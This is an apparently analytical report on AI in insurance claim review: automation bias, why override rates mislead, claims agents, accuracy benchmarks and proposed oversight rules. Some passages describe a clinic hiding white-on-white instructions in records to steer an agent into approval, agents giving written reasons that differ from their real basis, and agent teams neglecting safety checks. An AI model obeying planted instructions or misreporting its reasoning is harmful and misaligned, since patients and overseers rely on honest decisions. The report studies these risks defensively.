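Insurance reviewers and call screeners may also differ in what happens to them after a mistake. A reviewer who signs a wrongful denial will usually hear no more about it. But a screener who dismisses a call about a child in danger could face terrible consequences, so investigating is the cautious choice.

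### Why an override rate can't prove that review works

Regulators cannot tell how well reviewers catch errors just by counting how often they change the software's recommendations. A 2 percent override rate could result from software that is wrong 2 percent of the time and a perfect reviewer, or from software that is wrong 20 percent of the time and a reviewer who catches one error in ten.

Let *e* be the share of recommended denials that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct denials that the reviewer changes by mistake. Then:

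override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The share of recommendations that become wrongful denials is *e* × (1 − *c*). If an insurer reports only its override rate, a regulator cannot work out the three unknowns. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 recommended denials, all with the same override rate.

| Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct denials changed by mistake | Override rate | Wrongful denials sent out |
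|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 100 |

The reviewer in the last row changes the wrong 20 denials but would look exactly as diligent as the perfect reviewer.

A high rate is somewhat more informative because it at least means the reviewer isn't accepting everything. If clinicians in the WISeR pilot in Texas did approve 58 percent of the requests that software had not approved, they disagreed with it often. But the rate would not measure how many wrongful denials they missed.

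To find *e*, an insurer or regulator could have independent doctors decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendations. Comparing their decisions with the reviewers' would then give estimates of *c* and *f*. These estimates would be inexact because the independent doctors will make mistakes too, but they would be far more useful than the override rate alone.

### Which changes help reviewers catch errors

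The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which this reduced overreliance. But the doctors who used CORA and the experts who estimated tumor cells all decided first, and some still gave up correct judgments.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving clinicians a language model's opinion before and after they gave their own. Seventy American clinicians worked on written cases. They scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the clinicians went first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75 percent with ordinary reference sources alone. The clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 percent.

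This result is weaker evidence against deciding first than it appears. When the clinicians went first, the AI had access to their answers and seems to have copied them. In a sample of those cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent opinion 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. To get two independent judgments, an insurer would have to hide the doctor's answer from the software as well as the software's answer from the doctor. The researchers also planted no errors in the AI's advice, so they measured whether it helped clinicians overall, not whether clinicians caught mistakes in it.

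Deciding first also creates a record of what the reviewer thought before the software could influence them. An auditor could use it to see how often reviewers changed their decision to match the software's, and in which direction. However, the reviewer has to study every file in full, so the insurer loses much of the time it hoped to save.

Showing reviewers evidence instead of a verdict is promising, but its value depends on which evidence they see. The call screeners could consult original records that the program had not selected. The doctors who used CORA saw its answer alongside passages it had chosen and highlighted, and they were often misled when a passage seemed to fit. None of these experiments gave reviewers the records without a recommendation. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when a search found little and that distinguish sources that prove the answer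 from those that are merely on the same subject.

Explanations have often failed to help people judge machine recommendations. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 percent, a difference that could have been chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained many errors. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations do help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out alone. For example, a reviewer who can search the file can easily check "The policy requires an X-ray, and there is none in the file," but would need much longer to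 check "The patient's progress does not justify further care."

Training has not solved the problem either. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the course may have helped somewhat. Attitude also seems to matter. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. An insurer could choose skeptical reviewers, but it has little financial reason to do so.

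Beck and colleagues also offered half of their participants a bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth, and it made no difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, so a larger reward might work, but even a larger reward can't help people find errors they don't know how to recognize.

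## Claims agents built on language models

In most experiments on automation bias, the doctors could read both the whole case and the machine's advice. A claims agent also prepares the case, so it influences what the reviewer reads. Some insurers and their contractors now use agents for small property claims and for parts of medical review. In the systems they have described, a person still makes the final decision on a denial. Nearly everything published about how well these systems work comes from the companies that use or supply them.

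### Agents in use

The best-documented example is Project Nemo, which the German insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025. It handles claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts power to customers' refrigerators. The claims are small, up to 500 Australian dollars, but they arrive in large numbers after a storm, and they used to wait while staff dealt with more serious damage.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who claims $250 after a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide. Seven agents work on her claim:

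- A planner agent starts the work, and the payout agent reports back to it.
- A cyber agent oversees data security.
- A coverage agent checks that her policy covers spoiled food.
- A weather agent checks that a weather event matches the claim.
- A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
- A payout agent works out the amount.
- An audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

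The agents finish in less than five minutes. Allianz says that Nemo never automates the payout decision and that it has cut processing and settlement time by 80 percent. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the time fell from about seven days to less than one, and adds that experienced claims handlers receive any potential rejection. In April 2026, Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious, describing Nemo as "piloted" and as having "the potential to reduce" processing times.

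None of these accounts gives the number of claims Nemo has handled, the share it recommended rejecting or how often employees disagreed. Allianz compares the agents' output with the final outcomes, but if an employee accepts a wrong recommendation, the two will match and the comparison can't reveal the error.

If the agents need five minutes and some customers still wait most of a day, the employee's review is probably the slowest remaining step. An insurer that wants to pay faster will be tempted to shorten or drop that review. Allianz has already dropped it for many claims in its German pet insurance business, where software processed 49.7 percent of claims in 2025 without human involvement and passed uncertain cases to staff. The company does not state whether that software can reject a claim.

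Genzeon, whose backlog of decision letters CMS complained about, uses agents for medical review. According to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, simple programs handle request intake, while agents summarize clinical records, compare them with guidelines and sort requests by complexity. Genzeon says human oversight prevents inappropriate denials, but the article gives no evidence of how well this works. Genzeon's reviewers have a harder job than Allianz's because they have to read a long medical record to check a summary of it, while an Allianz employee can check Laura's claim against a weather report and a short policy.

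The American home and car insurer Allstate already uses a customer service agent called Ask Allstate to answer inquiries, and a more capable personal assistant should follow in early 2027, according to Hemenway's *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (2026). Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, said the company's AI platform had expanded to handle millions of service calls, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). Neither article describes the software as deciding claims. Still, if an assistant tells a customer that the policy doesn't cover a leak, the customer may never file a claim, and the insurer would then have no denial to report.

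### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor requests an MRI of a patient's lower back. The insurer covers the MRI after six weeks of physical therapy, or immediately if the patient has signs of nerve damage. The clinic sends 60 scanned pages.

The insurer's agent consists of a language model, written instructions and tools for reading documents, searching policies and sending messages. The model receives the instructions and the request as text and chooses an action, such as a search. The system carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again to get the next action. This repeats until the model recommends an outcome.

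1. The agent reads the pages and notes eight weeks of back pain and a referral for physical therapy. On page 41, a handwritten line mentions weakness in the left foot, a possible sign of nerve damage, but the scanning software garbles it.
2. The therapy notes are missing, so the agent asks the clinic for them. They show three weeks of sessions.
3. The agent searches the coverage policy for rules about back scans and therapy and finds the six-week rule. The exception for nerve damage is in another paragraph, which the search doesn't return.
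4. It drafts a reason: "The records show three weeks of physical therapy. The policy requires six."
5. It sends the file to a medical director as a proposed denial, with a one-page summary and the six-week rule highlighted.

The denial is wrong, even though the records show three weeks and the rule says six. A medical director who checks only the dates and the quoted rule will find no mistake. To catch the error, the director would have to read page 41 and know about the exception.

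Hill, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs and Agentic AI in Insurance Decision-Making*, describe this kind of search for accounting rules. They expect an agent to be accurate and transparent if it cites the exact section it used. Readers can easily check a quotation against its citation, but they can't tell from the citations whether the search missed a relevant paragraph.

### How agents differ from code lists and forecasts

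Cigna's PxDx compared two codes, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict produced a number of days along with a report on the patient. Neither is known to have written an argument for denying a particular claim. An agent can both choose the evidence and write the argument, so the two will naturally fit together. Doctors who used CORA, a system that cited medical texts, usually gave up a right answer when a cited passage seemed to support the wrong one.

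The written reason may also differ from the agent's actual basis for recommending a denial. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing what plausibly follows from the text before it, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to match that basis. This is an inference from how the models work, and no one has measured how often it happens in claims agents. An insurer, unlike a patient who has only the denial letter, could test for it by adding three more weeks of therapy notes to the MRI file and running the agent again. If the agent still recommended denial but gave a new reason, the missing therapy was probably not the basis for the first recommendation.

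The consulting firm EY is more optimistic in *Why agentic AI will transform insurance claims assessment*, which argues that insurers can resolve problems of trust by having agents document their reasoning and keep an audit trail. The audit trail would help, since a log of the pages the agent opened and the searches it ran would show that it never retrieved the exception for nerve damage. The written reasoning is much weaker evidence, because the reason an agent gives may not be its real one. This is also true of doctors, but a lawyer can question a doctor under oath, as will happen in the Cigna cases.

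AI can also invent support for an argument. According to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026), lawyers defending State Farm, a large American home insurer, against a former Los Angeles homeowner admitted in August 2026 that their filings contained fake court cases generated by AI. The example comes from a lawsuit rather than a claim decision. The homeowner's lawyers found the fake cases, but most people who receive a denial letter have no lawyer to check what it cites.

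An agent's behavior can change suddenly even if the coverage policy stays the same. If someone edits the instruction "ask for missing notes" to read "recommend denial if notes are missing", thousands of pending requests could become proposed denials. A vendor could cause a less obvious change by replacing the underlying model, and tests of the old version would then no longer show how the agent behaves. These examples are also inferences rather than reported failures, though Imsirovic of AM Best gave regulators a similar warning about vendors' updates.

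Agents also tend to repeat their mistakes. A search that misses the exception for nerve damage once will probably miss it in most similar files. PxDx had the same weakness, because a good reason left off its list was missing for every patient, but a doctor could find the gap by reading the list. An agent's misreading of a policy isn't written down anywhere, so an insurer would have to find it by checking decisions. Once found, it may be easier to correct than human error, because the insurer can fix the search and rerun every affected file, whereas 50 doctors may each misread the policy in a different way.

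Finally, a document can contain text that steers the agent. The model receives its instructions and the clinic's records in the same form, so it may process a sentence in a record as an instruction. A dishonest clinic could add a line in white text on a white page instructing the agent to report that the patient meets every criterion. This would mostly cause wrongful approvals, so insurers have a strong reason to guard against it. But doctors' letters are supposed to persuade, and a filter that is too strict could harm patients by removing legitimate arguments for treatment.

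### Several agents on one file

Nemo divides each claim among several agents, and one of them reviews the process. Recent research suggests that dividing the work can make a system less safe and that a reviewing agent may not solve the problem.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to either fall short on patient safety or exceed the budget, so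 the task is a fair stand-in for the conflict between cost and care in insurance.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of a program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. An insurer therefore can't assume that a model that works well alone, or in a team on another task, will work well in a team that handles claims.

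The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and, when they noticed that it would miss sick patients, less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

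The table shows how other arrangements compared with the ordinary team in the sepsis task, after adjusting for differences between the models.

| Arrangement | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety document | +15.2 points |
| Team with one agent responsible for overall safety | +26.4 points |
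| Team with both the document and the responsible agent | +31.8 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Unlike a reviewer, the agent responsible for safety could change any part of the program.

These results give reason to doubt that Nemo's audit agent adds much protection, but they don't show that Nemo is unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues tested no insurance task and no models other than Claude. They also used the single agent's choice as the standard, and the teams' programs did save money. The greater risk is in medical review, where an agent that compares a summary with the guidelines may rely on another agent to have included everything important in the summary.

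### Extra scrutiny without a denial

An agent that requests documents and routes files also affects how long people wait. A lawsuit over older software shows how hard it is to prove such harm. In December 2022, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm, alleging that its algorithms sent Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny. Riian Wynn, who is also Black, later joined the case.

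Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. According to her allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), State Farm took almost four months to decide her claim and then paid only for damage inside the house. While she waited, the roof leaked into her kitchen and bathrooms. In March 2022, a storm tore off the roof covering shared by Wynn's townhome and its neighbors. A white neighbor, also a State Farm customer, had similar damage and filed a claim the same day as Wynn. Wynn says State Farm asked her for more documents and inspections than the neighbor, took about three months longer and covered less.

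The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. State Farm settled 39 percent of white customers' claims and 30 percent of Black customers' claims within a month. It asked 46 percent of white customers and 64 percent of Black customers for additional material. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could have causes other than an algorithm, such as different kinds of damage. The complaint does not indicate whether the analysis accounted for such factors.

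According to the plaintiffs, State Farm has used software since at least 2018 to predict fraud and decide which claims to pay quickly. Such software can discriminate without using race, because other customer information may be correlated with race. It can also reinforce its own errors. If investigators look harder at one group's claims, they will find more fraud there, and the software will learn to flag that group more often. In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) objected that the plaintiffs had not specified which tools they meant.

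In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the claims but let a third claim continue under the Fair Housing Act, a federal law against discrimination in housing. She held that the law, which covers services connected with a home, can apply to how an insurer processes claims. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that State Farm meant to discriminate, but they must eventually show that a specific policy caused the difference.

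The plaintiffs have had trouble finding out what software State Farm uses. In February 2024, more than a year after Huskey sued, a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. He told the two sides to identify the tools first. In January 2025, another magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and no court has found that State Farm discriminated.

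Other homeowners have made similar allegations. A couple in Alabama accused State Farm of giving their claims extra scrutiny because of race and disability, according to LegalReader's *State Farm Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird mentions several such cases against property insurers in *Insurance Insights* (2026).

A claims agent could cause the same harm and make it even harder to trace. A fraud program usually produces a score, which an expert can compare across groups. An agent might ask one customer for two documents and another for five, with a sensible reason each time. No one could detect this from the insurer's denial rate or by checking whether a person signed each denial. To find a pattern, someone would have to compare the number of requests and the waiting times for similar claims.

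Software can also change what a doctor asks for. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas for the WISeR pilot, sells a system that suggests alternatives, such as performing a procedure without a hospital stay, while the doctor is preparing a request. This may spare the patient an unnecessary night in the hospital. But if the suggestion is wrong and the doctor accepts it, the patient has no denial to appeal.

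### Requests and appeals written by AI

Doctors and hospitals use the same technology to get treatment approved. Humata's software finds the relevant notes in a hospital's records and assembles them into an approval request, and Innovaccer's prepares requests and drafts appeals, according to TechTarget. Both companies also review requests for Medicare under WISeR. In principle, a hospital in Ohio could use Innovaccer's software to write a request that Innovaccer then reviews.

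Patients can give a general-purpose chatbot their denial letter and ask it to draft an appeal. This could help many people, because few patients appeal now. Someone too ill to write a letter may still be able to check and sign one.

Published appeal figures don't separate AI-written letters from others, so AI's effect on the number and cost of appeals can only be estimated. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. If AI doubled that number and each additional appeal cost the insurer $50, roughly what PHTI estimates for a round of prior authorization, insurers would spend about $24 million more a year. An appeal probably costs more than that because a different doctor should examine the case. Even at $200 each, the additional appeals would cost about $94 million across plans that together have more than 30 million members, or about $3 per member.

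Insurers would spend far more on the treatments themselves if many of the new appeals succeeded. That would be an improvement if the original denials were wrong. But the share of appeals that succeed would probably fall, because people would also appeal weaker cases that weren't worth the effort before. A lower reversal rate would not show that insurers had become more accurate.

The "bot wars" that participants in PHTI's workshop described could raise administrative costs even if each exchange becomes cheaper. If software halves the cost of handling a message but the number of messages triples, total spending rises by half. More appeals could also lengthen waits, which would push insurers to use agents for appeals too. One model would then assess a letter written by another, perhaps before anyone at the insurer had opened the patient's record.

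AI-written letters can also contain invented facts, such as a symptom the patient never had. A doctor who signs one without reading it makes the same mistake Cigna's medical directors allegedly made, and gives the insurer good reason to distrust that doctor's next request.

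## How accurately language models decide claims

Companies that use claims agents have published little about how often the agents are wrong, but researchers have begun to test the underlying language models on claims with known answers. In the most detailed of these tests, the best models were right in 80 percent of cases about whether the insurer should pay. Human claims experts were right in 97 percent of a sample of the same cases, though they had more help.

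### How InsClaimBench works

*InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University in China, contains 3,780 invented claims for car, property and health insurance. Claims experts, assisted by language models, broke policies and laws down into single rules, each either true or false for a given claim. The experts also wrote formulas that turn these true-or-false values into a decision and a payout. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote claim files with facts that made each rule true or false as planned. The correct decision and payout for each claim come from applying the formulas to the planned values.

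The rules fall into three groups, or modules. One covers whether the contract and the claimant meet the requirements for a claim. Another, called event and causation, covers what happened and what caused the loss. The last covers whether the policy includes or excludes such a loss. The insurer should pay only if the claim passes all three.

In one example, a patient injured in an accident submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The treatment fell within the policy's waiting period, when coverage does not yet apply, but the policy makes an exception for accidents. Subtracting 2,000 yuan that the policy doesn't cover and 10,000 yuan that the patient has recovered elsewhere leaves 12,000 yuan. The insurer pays half of the first 10,000 yuan and all of the other 2,000, for a total of 7,000 yuan. If the patient had been ill instead, the exception would not apply and the correct payout would be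 zero.

The researchers used changes like this to test whether a model's decisions depend on the facts. They wrote 375 basic claims and about nine variants of each. Every variant reverses the answer to a chosen rule and leaves unrelated facts alone. A model that defaults to the usual outcome for a familiar kind of claim may get the original right, but it will get the variant wrong if the changed fact should reverse the decision.

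### The scores of six models

The researchers used separate requests to ask each model about the single rules, the modules and the whole claim. If a model answered that the insurer should pay, they also asked how much. An amount counted as correct only if it was within 1 yuan or 0.01 percent of the right answer, whichever was larger.

| Who decided | Single rules right | Claims with every rule right | Pay-or-deny decision right | Decision and amount both right |
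|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 36.9% | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6% | 32.0% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1% | 26.5% | 77.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 26.4% | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3% | 14.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% | 15.0% | 74.2% | 47.5% |
| Human experts (sample) | 94.0% | 92.5% | 96.8% | 96.3% (amount only) |

Every model was least accurate on medical claims, deciding 65 to 74 percent of them correctly. Kimi K2.6 was right on 87 percent of car claims but 70 percent of medical ones.

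*InsClaimBench* does not report wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately. This is a serious gap, because a model with a 20 percent error rate could be denying many valid claims or approving many invalid ones.

None of the six models was among the strongest available in December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Three are "Flash" models, which developers design to be fast and cheap. The strongest models would probably score higher, but an insurer with millions of small claims might still choose a cheaper one.

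When the fact changed in a variant should have reversed a module's answer, models that had judged the original correctly got the variant wrong 29 to 40 percent of the time. Even when a model judged every changed rule correctly and had the original amount right, it got the new amount wrong in 9 to 19 percent of pairs.

### How small errors add up

Each claim in *InsClaimBench* requires about 23 rule judgments. If a model had a 97 percent chance of getting each judgment right, and its errors were independent of one another, the chance of getting all 23 right would be 0.97²³, or about 0.50. The model would therefore make at least one mistake in about half of all claims.

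This kind of calculation is nearly right for GPT-5.6 Sol. From the model's accuracy of 95.5 percent, it predicts that the model would get every rule right in about 35 percent of claims, and the actual figure was 36.9 percent. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it predicts about 4 percent, but the actual figure was 26.5 percent. DeepSeek's errors must have clustered in certain claims, leaving more of the others free of mistakes.

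Errors are also concentrated in certain rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged one property insurance rule in 77 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged whether a property expense fell under an exclusion in the contract in 44 percent of cases. An insurer could easily base a denial on that rule, and the model's high average accuracy doesn't show how often it misapplies the rule.

A model can misjudge a rule and still decide the claim correctly, for example when a claim fails two requirements and the model recognizes only one of the failures. The researchers also asked for the decision in a separate request, so a wrong answer about a rule did not feed into it. In 48 to 67 percent of claims, depending on the model, at least one rule judgment was wrong but the decision was right. In 2 to 5 percent, every rule judgment was right but the decision was wrong.

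A correct denial can still harm the patient if the stated reason is wrong. The denial letter could ask the patient for a document that makes no difference, or the patient's doctor could argue about the wrong requirement on appeal.

### Why event and causation scored lowest

All six models did worst on the event and causation module, where they were right in 70 to 76 percent of claims. *InsClaimBench* does not explain why, but its worked example suggests two possible reasons.

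The module combines several difficult questions. In the example, a model has to decide whether a covered medical event occurred and whether the expenses were related to it, reasonable and necessary. It then has to check the waiting period and any exception to it, because missing an exception reverses the answer.

The models may also have misjudged what belonged in the event and causation module, because they worked without the text of the rules. In the example, the waiting period falls under event and causation, though a reader could reasonably expect it under coverage. A model could make that mistake and still interpret the claim correctly. Two other results fit this explanation. When GPT-5.6 Sol got event and causation wrong, its final decision was also wrong 42 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for errors in the other two modules. The human experts, who had the rules,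 did better on event and causation than on either of the other modules.

### How well people decide the same claims

Four claims experts, working in two pairs, reviewed about a tenth of the claim families without seeing the answers. They were slightly less accurate than the two best models on single rules but far better at whole decisions.

The models did worse partly because of the test's design. The experts had the rules and worked through them before deciding the claim. The models decided each claim in a fresh request, without the rules or their own earlier answers. The gap of about 17 points would probably shrink if both had the same material.

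One of the experts' scores is also hard to believe. They got 6 percent of individual rules wrong but made no mistakes in 92.5 percent of claims. Both figures can be right only if the experts misjudged most of the rules in the other 7.5 percent of claims. The paper does not explain this.

The two experts in each pair had the same tidy file and the same rules, and they agreed on about 91 percent of their judgments. Insurers' own reviewers may well disagree more often, because real records are messier. The closest measure of those reviewers' errors is the inspector general's finding that 13 percent of the requests Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules. That figure covers only denials, so it can't be compared with a model's error rate on all claims.

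### Tests on medical coverage

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports errors in both directions. The researchers wrote three cases for each of 74 cancer drug treatments in the coverage guidelines of South Korea's national health insurance. The patient qualified in one case and did not qualify in another. The third case left out a necessary fact, so the right answer was that eligibility could not be determined. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the guidelines and the facts of each case. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 88.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

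| Correct answer | Share of cases the models got wrong |
|---|---|
| Patient qualifies | 1 to 7% |
| Patient does not qualify | 3 to 14% |
| A necessary fact is missing | 30 to 55% |

When a fact was missing, the models usually assumed that the patient met the condition. They wrongly answered that the patient did not qualify in only 0 to 5 percent of these cases. In an American prior authorization system, this tendency would favor patients. In South Korea it could cost the hospital money, because the review there happens after treatment. However, the models' instructions favored neither outcome, and if an insurer told a model to deny incomplete requests, the same missing facts could lead to denials.

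Most of the models also missed a condition that appeared only in the guidelines' footnotes. Telling them to check every condition step by step made no significant difference. The utilization review nurse and three cancer specialists who checked the answers initially agreed on 95 percent of the cases.

An agent has to handle a request from start to finish, not just answer one question about a prepared summary. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates an insurance office with a handbook of 1,290 documents. In 25 of its tasks, an agent took in a treatment request, checked the policy, did the work of both the nurse and the doctor, and issued a decision. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed these tasks correctly 41 percent of the time.

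The 59 percent of tasks that failed may include requests the agent decided correctly, because a task also failed if the agent skipped a required step or wrote a poor review note. GPT-5.5 completed 32 percent of the insurer's tasks on average, but only 12 percent in all three attempts. Across all the agents and tasks, errors of medical or procedural judgment caused 35 percent of failures, the largest share. Invented facts caused less than 1 percent, so a reviewer who only checked whether the agent's citations were real would miss nearly all the errors.

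Chen and colleagues also had one agent request treatment on a hospital's behalf while another reviewed the request for the insurer. None of the 23 runs met all the requirements on both sides. In 18 of them, the insurer's agent never completed the doctor's decision.

Somewhat newer models have not clearly done better on the insurer's tasks. Johnson and Naimi (*When Agent Governance Helps*, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 8 percent of them without extra help and 39 percent with a checklist based on the policy for that case. With a similar checklist, Claude Opus 5 completed nine of 25 (36 percent), but it completed 72 percent of the tasks in which it prepared a hospital's requests. With so few tasks, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

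### What the tests leave out

The files in *InsClaimBench* are complete and consistent, whereas real claim files have missing pages and contradictory notes. Seo and colleagues removed some facts but still gave the models a neat list of the rest.

When medical facts are scarce, irrelevant details can affect a model's decision. In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, which is much older than current models, choose between two ways of rebuilding the tongue after cancer surgery. It approved the more complex operation in 73 percent of runs for a 30-year-old Asian man and 30 percent for a 30-year-old Black man with identical medical details. The pattern changed when the prompt also described the patients as wealthy, with figures of 57 percent for Black patients and 24 percent for white ones. After the researchers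 added details of the tumor and stated that the complex operation should work better, the model chose that operation almost every time regardless of race, but still for only 77 percent of heavy drinkers and 60 percent of drug users.

These tests also present each claim without the insurer's past decisions, which a claims agent might look up. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave three models refund and claim requests that were close calls, along with nearly identical past cases. Changing the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points, with the rules and the request unchanged. The effect was much smaller when the past cases resembled a different request. An insurer with wrongful denials in its records could therefore repeat them in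 similar close cases, even if its model scores well on claims presented alone.

None of these papers describes a test with hidden instructions or forged records in the file, so a model's score can't show how the model would respond to a clinic that tried to manipulate it.

Appeals also get little attention. *HealthAdminBench* includes them among its 135 office tasks, but these involve working with hospital records and insurers' websites, not deciding the appeal for the insurer. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) used real appeals in New York and California to test whether a model can predict when an independent reviewer will overturn a denial. The test gave models only short descriptions, which Gartner considers insufficient for deciding a case, since reviewers can read the patient's records and request more. Real appeal outcomes are also an incomplete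 standard for judging accuracy, because they leave out wrongful approvals and denials that nobody appealed.

An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight, but an insurer gains from some mistakes and loses from others. Suppose two models each decide 1,000 claims and get 100 wrong. The first wrongly denies 10 claims and wrongly approves 90, while the second wrongly denies 90 and wrongly approves 10. Both are 90 percent accurate, but an insurer that compared them by total payouts would probably prefer the second.

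## Oversight requirements tested against the cases

A model can have a high accuracy score even if most of its mistakes favor the insurer, and a doctor can sign a denial without noticing a mistake in it. Eight requirements could address the failures at Cigna, UnitedHealth and the companies in the WISeR pilot. Some are already law in a few states or have the support of doctors or scholars, while others are inferences from the cases and experiments. All eight concern denials on medical grounds, and an insurer could comply with any of them only on paper.

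### Software may approve but never deny

A program may approve a request in full without human help, but it may not deny, shorten or postpone care, or recommend doing so. If it can't approve a request, a clinician receives the file with no proposed outcome, score or draft reason.

Most state laws are looser and let software recommend a denial if a person takes part in the decision. The ban on recommendations matters because reviewers tend to accept them. Under it, PxDx could not have operated as it did, since Cigna's doctors received batches of proposed denials. The ban would also have kept the 16.6-day forecast from the naviHealth medical director who cited it before Frances Walter lost her coverage.

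Mello and colleagues propose nearly the same rule. Insurers would attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommended denial.

A reviewer could still guess what the program found. If software approves 880 of 1,000 requests, the reviewer knows the other 120 failed some check and may read them looking for the flaw. The insurer could weaken this hint by also sending the reviewer 30 randomly chosen requests that the software would have approved, so that one file in five is an easy approval. At $50 a review, this would cost $1,500, and 30 patients would wait longer for an answer. This idea is inferred from the experiments, and no published study appears to have tested it on claims reviewers.

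The larger cost is paying for care that patients didn't need. An ordinary review of a nerve test would have cost Cigna more than a denial saved, so under this rule Cigna would probably have kept paying about $2.4 million a year for those tests.

An insurer could comply on paper by renaming the recommendation, since a red label reading "criterion 4 not met" gives a doctor the same hint as "deny". It could also set the software to approve almost nothing, or have it request documents until the clinic gives up. To catch this, regulators would have to check what the reviewer sees on screen and track the automatic approval rate and how long document requests stay open.

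### The reviewer decides before seeing the agent's answer

The reviewer opens the records as the clinic sent them and enters a decision with a reason. The reviewer may see the agent's summary, highlighted passages or conclusion only after the system locks this entry. If the reviewer then changes the decision, the system keeps both versions.

This would let a person notice a handwritten line on page 41 that a scanner had garbled. Cigna's doctors would have had to get the patient's record first, because PxDx gave them little more than the codes.

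The CORA experiment showed that people who decide first can still be misled by bad advice. One remedy is to let a first decision to approve stand unless a second clinician, who has seen neither the first decision nor the agent's, also decides to deny. This would protect patients from a persuasive but wrong argument, though it would also preserve some mistaken approvals. The remedy is another inference, but the EU AI Act has a similar rule for certain biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

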